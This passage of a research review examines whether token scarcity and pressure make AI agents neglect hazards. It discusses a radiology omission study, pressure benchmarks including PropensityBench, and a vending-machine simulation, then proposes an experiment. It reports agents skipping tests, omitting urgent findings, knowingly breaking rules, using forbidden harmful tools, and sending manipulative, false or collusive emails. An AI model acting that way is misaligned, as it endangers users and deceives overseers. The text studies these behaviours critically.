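The debt grows when d is more than three times s and shrinks when it is less. These figures are averages, and the calculation assumes that the agent can always find more checks to skip on the same terms. In a real project, most skipped tests would do no harm and a few would do a great deal.

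This kind of debt is a structural effect that stays with the project, so replacing the model would not clear it. The agent may also have no reason to avoid it. The tenant has to repay her own loan, but if an agent's training rewarded it only for the current session, the problems it leaves for the next session don't count towards its objective.

A developer can stop the growth by giving one session enough tokens to catch up. In the example with 1,000 tokens to spare, an extra 3,500 in the second session would be enough to finish all the inherited work, and later sessions could go back to running their tests within the normal budget.

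## Neglect of what lies outside the task

Tunneling predicts that an agent short of tokens will overlook important things its task doesn't mention, as well as skipping parts of the task itself, such as tests. For example, a coding agent might open a settings file to fix a date format and not report that a line in the same file leaves a customer database open to anyone. Models do make omissions like this, but the clearest evidence comes from a study in which nothing was scarce. Most studies of agents under pressure combine scarcity with other stresses, so they can't show that scarcity was the cause.

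### Narrow reports without scarcity

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow request makes a model leave out an urgent finding that it would otherwise report. The idea comes from research on inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing miss another in plain view. In one experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the image.

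Shin created 64 written radiology cases by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight urgent findings, such as trapped air compressing a lung. Four models received each case with three different instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule. These are the shares of cases in which the model reported the urgent finding:

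| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |

The results for the strict instruction are unsurprising, but the focused instruction didn't tell the models to leave anything out. The models also did the task they were given. In a later run, GPT-4o completed the nodule assessment in 88% of cases and omitted the urgent finding in 80%.

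The models had no stated token budget, deadline or price, so the instruction alone narrowed what they reported. Their focused reports could still be mistaken for tunneling caused by scarcity. This makes neglect harder to diagnose in ordinary use, because a developer who gives an agent a tight token budget may also tell it to stick to the task. If the agent then doesn't mention the open database, the instruction could fully explain the omission.

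Shin calls the difference between the open and focused results the inattentional gap. For each case, it is

gap = R(open) − R(focused),

where R is 1 if the model reports the urgent finding and 0 if it doesn't. Shin averages the gap only over cases where R(open) is 1, so a model that can't recognise a finding doesn't count as having neglected it.

A similar gap appeared with images. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. While counting ribs, the two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models reported it in 79% to 96% of images.

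Shin also varied how many questions about the nodule the models had to answer in 24 of the written cases. With no specific question, they reported every urgent finding in responses averaging 1,770 characters. A single question cut reporting to almost zero and the average response to 189 characters. With three questions, responses grew to 1,046 characters and Haiku again reported most of the findings (88%), while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Haiku's recovery is evidence against the questions competing for the model's attention, since three should then have been worse than one. Shin proposes that a narrow question reduces how much the model sets out to cover.

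A tight token budget might therefore cause neglect by making an agent write less. But Shin didn't limit the length of responses, so it isn't clear whether short answers cause omissions or whether narrow questions cause both the short answers and the omissions.

### The exception and the second reviewer

Stronger models did not reliably do better. Shin tested three on the same 24 cases, and GPT-5 reported none of the urgent findings under the focused instruction. That result covers only nine cases, because GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the urgent findings under either of the narrow instructions.

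The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which reported the urgent finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrow instructions. In another run, it still reported the finding in 96% of cases when explicitly told to mention nothing else. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much their training favors following instructions over reporting dangers. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it. If it is right, a larger token budget might not make the other models report more.

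Shin had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check each of GPT-4o mini's focused reports against the original case and flag any critical finding the report omitted. It caught all 24 findings that GPT-4o mini had left out. On 24 cases with no urgent finding, it raised three false alarms, none of which reported a nonexistent emergency. A developer could have a second model review a coding agent's work in the same way, though the review would use additional tokens.

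The study has several weaknesses. Shin worked alone, and built the 64 cases from templates, so the cases are not independent tests. Two of the four models being tested also judged the responses, and no radiologist checked their decisions. The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have missed any finding mentioned later. When Shin repeated the focused condition three weeks later and had the judges read full responses, the OpenAI models reported about 20% of the findings instead of 8% or 9%. The gap is still large, but the original figures probably exaggerate it.

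### Whether the models were only obeying

One objection is that the models did what the user asked, so they neglected nothing. Shin replies that instructions cause inattentional blindness in people too. Viewers miss the gorilla in the well-known basketball video because they were told to count passes. In another study Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether a patient had melanoma.

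This is a good reply if the concern is safety, since a patient with a collapsed lung is in danger whatever the reason for the omission, but it is weaker as an argument about attention. People who miss the gorilla are usually surprised to learn it was there, whereas a model may have processed the collapsed lung and left it out because the user asked about something else. Shin measured only what the models reported and accepts that the mechanism probably differs from the human one.

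Researchers could look inside the model, since asking it afterwards wouldn't settle the question when it can reread the case. If ideas related to the collapsed lung are as active under the focused instruction as under the open one, the model is processing the finding but leaving it out of the report. If they are much less active, the instruction has changed the processing itself, which would be closer to a change in attention.

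### Pressure to break a rule

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested agents in situations where following the rules made it hard or impossible to reach the goal. It compared low-pressure and high-pressure versions of 1,000 adapted tasks in travel planning, web browsing, general tool use and medical advice. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying, but the fastest train arrived five hours too late.

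| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents under pressure sacrifice safety to get results. The figures for GPT-4o fit this conclusion, and those for Llama fit it weakly. The other three models followed fewer rules and also reached fewer goals, which could mean that the high-pressure tasks were harder.

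Jiang and Tang list scarcity as one of three sources of pressure, alongside obstacles such as failing tools and social pressure such as a pleading user, but they don't vary it separately. The Tokyo task comes closest to separating them. The agent booked a flight as an exception to the rule when the request included urgent language, and refused when it didn't. Both versions had the same deadline and the same trains, so time was equally short and the urgent wording appears to have made the difference. But this is a single pair of transcripts chosen as an illustration, and Jiang and Tang don't report how often the pattern occurred.

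Knowingly breaking a rule is also different from overlooking it. The agent that booked the flight mentioned the rule in its reasoning and argued that the traveller's need was more important. An agent that was tunneling would not have considered the rule. Jiang and Tang do think smaller models such as Qwen3-8B broke rules mainly because they lost track of them, which they attribute to limited capacity.

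In an earlier experiment, Jiang and Tang made the travel tasks harder without adding any urgency. They extended some runs beyond 50 steps and introduced occasional tool errors in others. Both changes made agents break more rules. An agent that follows fewer rules late in a long task may therefore be reacting to the length of the conversation or to tool errors rather than to a shortage.

Jiang and Tang also tried removing the pressure. In one call, the model turned the user's request and the error messages into a neutral summary, and in a separate call it planned from that summary. This reduced the drop in rule-following from 22.4 points to 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. They say the improvement confirms that perceived pressure causes the violations. However, the summary also shortened the conversation and removed the raw error messages, and either change could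 have helped.

### More pressure and more chances

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with separate time and resource conditions. In each of its 979 simulated workplace scenarios, an agent has two tools for finishing its task. One is permitted but always returns an error, and the other is forbidden because it would cause serious harm. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, and the researchers record whether it uses the forbidden tool. Across 12 models, the average rate of forbidden-tool use was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% by the end.

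The six kinds of pressure concern time, money, resources, threats to the agent, offers of power, and weak oversight. The time and resource conditions each change several things at once, so neither tests scarcity alone. As deadlines get closer in the time condition, the stated consequences of delay get worse, monitoring becomes more frequent, and the agent is offered more resources. The resource condition combines less processing power and memory with more expensive tools and less reliable data. In every condition, the messages also come from increasingly senior people.

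The shortages existed only in the messages, and agents had up to 12 turns to respond however few resources they were told were left. The benchmark therefore tests the effect of telling an agent about a shortage, mixed with urgency, authority and the difficulty caused by a broken tool. All six kinds of pressure, including offers of power, made agents more likely to use the forbidden tool, so a shortage isn't necessary for the effect.

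The comparison also has the same problem as the slingshot game, because agents under pressure had more chances to go wrong. The score without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the score with pressure covers up to 13 rounds and counts any use of the forbidden tool. Suppose a model has the same probability p of using it in every round, whatever the messages contain. Its chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds is

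1 − (1 − p)¹³.

The last column below applies this formula to each model's rate without pressure.

| Model | Rate without pressure | Rate after all rounds | Rate expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |

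Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash has an increase larger than repetition at a constant rate can explain. The formula gives an upper limit on how much repetition can explain, because it assumes that every scenario is equally likely to go wrong. In practice, a model that refuses in one round will often refuse in the next for the same reason. Pressure may therefore have affected other models too, but showing this would require a control group that receives 12 neutral messages.

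When GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B used the forbidden tool, they did so immediately after a pressure message more than 90% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues see this as a sign that pressure overrides safety training. But a neutral message asking the agent to continue might also have prompted it to try the only tool it hadn't used.

As in the Tokyo task, the models hadn't overlooked the rule. When asked directly, they correctly answered in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool. Both studies are relevant to concerns about agents under pressure, but neither included an unrelated hazard that an agent might fail to notice.

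### Low stock and misleading emails

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a commerce simulation in which shortages arose from the agents' own business decisions. Each run typically had four agents managing competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. The agents ordered stock, set prices and could email one another. Their instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

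The 20 runs involved 13 models and produced 2,583 emails between agents. A language model classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to fix prices or otherwise collude.

Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was in the lowest quarter for that run, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 12% of an agent's emails were otherwise misaligned, that ratio would put the share at about 18% when stock was low. The association was nearly as strong when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself (1.51, interval 1.02 to 2.24), so it isn't just due to some models both sending more misaligned emails and keeping less stock. Falling revenue had no clear link to misaligned emails, but the interval of 0.28 to 2.45 is too wide to rule out a substantial effect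 in either direction.

The result for low stock depends on which language model judges the emails. With two other models as judges, the odds ratios were 1.36 and 1.31, and both intervals included 1, which would mean no association. The ratio fell to 1.10 (interval 0.71 to 1.70) when Li and colleagues counted only emails that all three judges had flagged, but it was statistically significant when they counted emails flagged by at least two.

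A breakdown by type may explain the disagreement. Low stock was strongly associated with manipulation, such as inventing urgency to get a better deal (odds ratio 8.61, interval 2.60 to 39.15), but had little association with false claims (1.07, interval 0.70 to 1.63). Manipulation is harder to define than a false claim, which software can often check against the simulation's records. Requiring all three judges to agree may therefore have removed many of the emails behind the association. This breakdown was exploratory, and the wide interval for manipulation leaves the size of that association very uncertain.

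Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether agents with low stock misled others to get supplies or skipped checks because they were overloaded. The breakdown favours the first explanation, because if a shortage made agents too preoccupied to check their facts, false claims should have become more common, and there is little sign that they did. An agent with no stock also has an obvious reason to pressure another agent that has goods to sell.

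Another possible explanation is that agents short of stock have more opportunities to manipulate. They probably send more requests for goods, and a request offers more scope for manipulation than a greeting or a price update. Comparing only emails that ask for similar quantities of goods would help to rule this out. Even then, the simulation would not show that low stock caused the manipulation, because the researchers didn't assign stock levels at random, and running the business badly might lead to both.

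The agents often didn't check facts, whatever their stock. Of 755 emails with at least one claim that a tool could have checked, only 20.5% came immediately after a relevant check. Agents also made false claims about payments soon after reading their payment records. In 73% of the 137 such claims, the agent had read its record within the previous simulated day. Raising such an agent's budget might not improve its accuracy, because lack of access to the information wasn't the main problem.

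### A test that could separate the causes

To find out whether scarcity makes agents overlook hazards, a researcher would have to vary three things separately: the real token limit, what the agent reads about it, and the breadth of its instructions. Every agent would also need the same chances to notice something. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and the files it reads contain six unrelated hazards, such as an open customer database or a backup that has been failing for a month. The real cap and the budget statement could be combined like this:

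| Real cap | True statement | False statement | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | Unrelated sentence |
| 200,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | Unrelated sentence |

The placebo is necessary because adding any sentence to a prompt can change the results, as it did in the program-repair experiment. Half of the runs in each condition would use a focused instruction to fix the bug, and the rest would use an open instruction to fix it and report anything urgent.

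The software should show every agent the same files, in the same order, within the first 10,000 tokens. If agents chose which files to open, those with smaller budgets might read fewer and have fewer chances to notice a hazard. Agents should also be able to submit a report at any time, so that what they notice can be recorded even if they are cut off before the closing message.

The main score would be the share of hazards the agent reported, out of those it had read. It should include only reports made before the same point in every condition, such as 18,000 tokens. Otherwise, agents with the larger cap would have longer to report, and agents given a falsely low figure would discover that nothing happens when they pass it.

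Some hazards should take only a sentence to report, and others should require about 3,000 tokens of investigation first. An agent that plans well might skip the investigations when its budget is low, but it would have little reason to leave out a valuable one-sentence warning.

| Main cause | Reports per hazard read | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The same in every budget condition | The total by the end of the run falls under the real 20,000-token cap, whatever the statement |
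| Belief about the budget | Fall when the stated figure is low, whether it is true or false | If the agent is planning, mainly the hazards that need investigation go unreported |
| Affect | Fall when the stated figure is low, including for one-sentence warnings | Urgent wording makes the drop larger, and removing the increase in desperation activity reverses it |
| Instruction | Fall under the focused instruction, whatever the cap or statement | The open instruction restores the reports without any change in budget |

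The two placebo conditions have identical inputs until the smaller cap ends the run, so their rates of reports before 18,000 tokens should differ only by chance. A consistent difference would mean that something besides the cap had changed.

Belief and affect are the hardest causes to separate, because both depend on how many tokens the agent is told it has left. Researchers could subtract the extra "desperate" vector activity that a low number causes, then check whether the agent can still give the correct number of remaining tokens. If it can't, the subtraction may also have removed information about the budget. If it can, and its reports recover, that points to affect, while no recovery points to planning or a habit from training.

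Several causes could also act together. For example, a low budget figure might reduce reports only when the instruction is focused, because the agent uses the narrow request to decide what to drop. The strongest evidence for tunneling would be a drop in one-sentence warnings under a low figure, even when the agent has been asked for them, while it fixes the bug at least as well as before. If it also fixes fewer bugs, it is doing worse in general rather than focusing more on the task.

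The experiment would need many hazards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 independent opportunities to report a hazard in each of the two groups. Six hazards in the same run aren't independent, and neither are many copies of the same hazard. In Shin's study, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 8% figure widened from 2–14% to 0–23% when the analysis accounted for cases that shared a template. Writing more kinds of hazard would therefore be more useful than running the same few hazards thousands of times.
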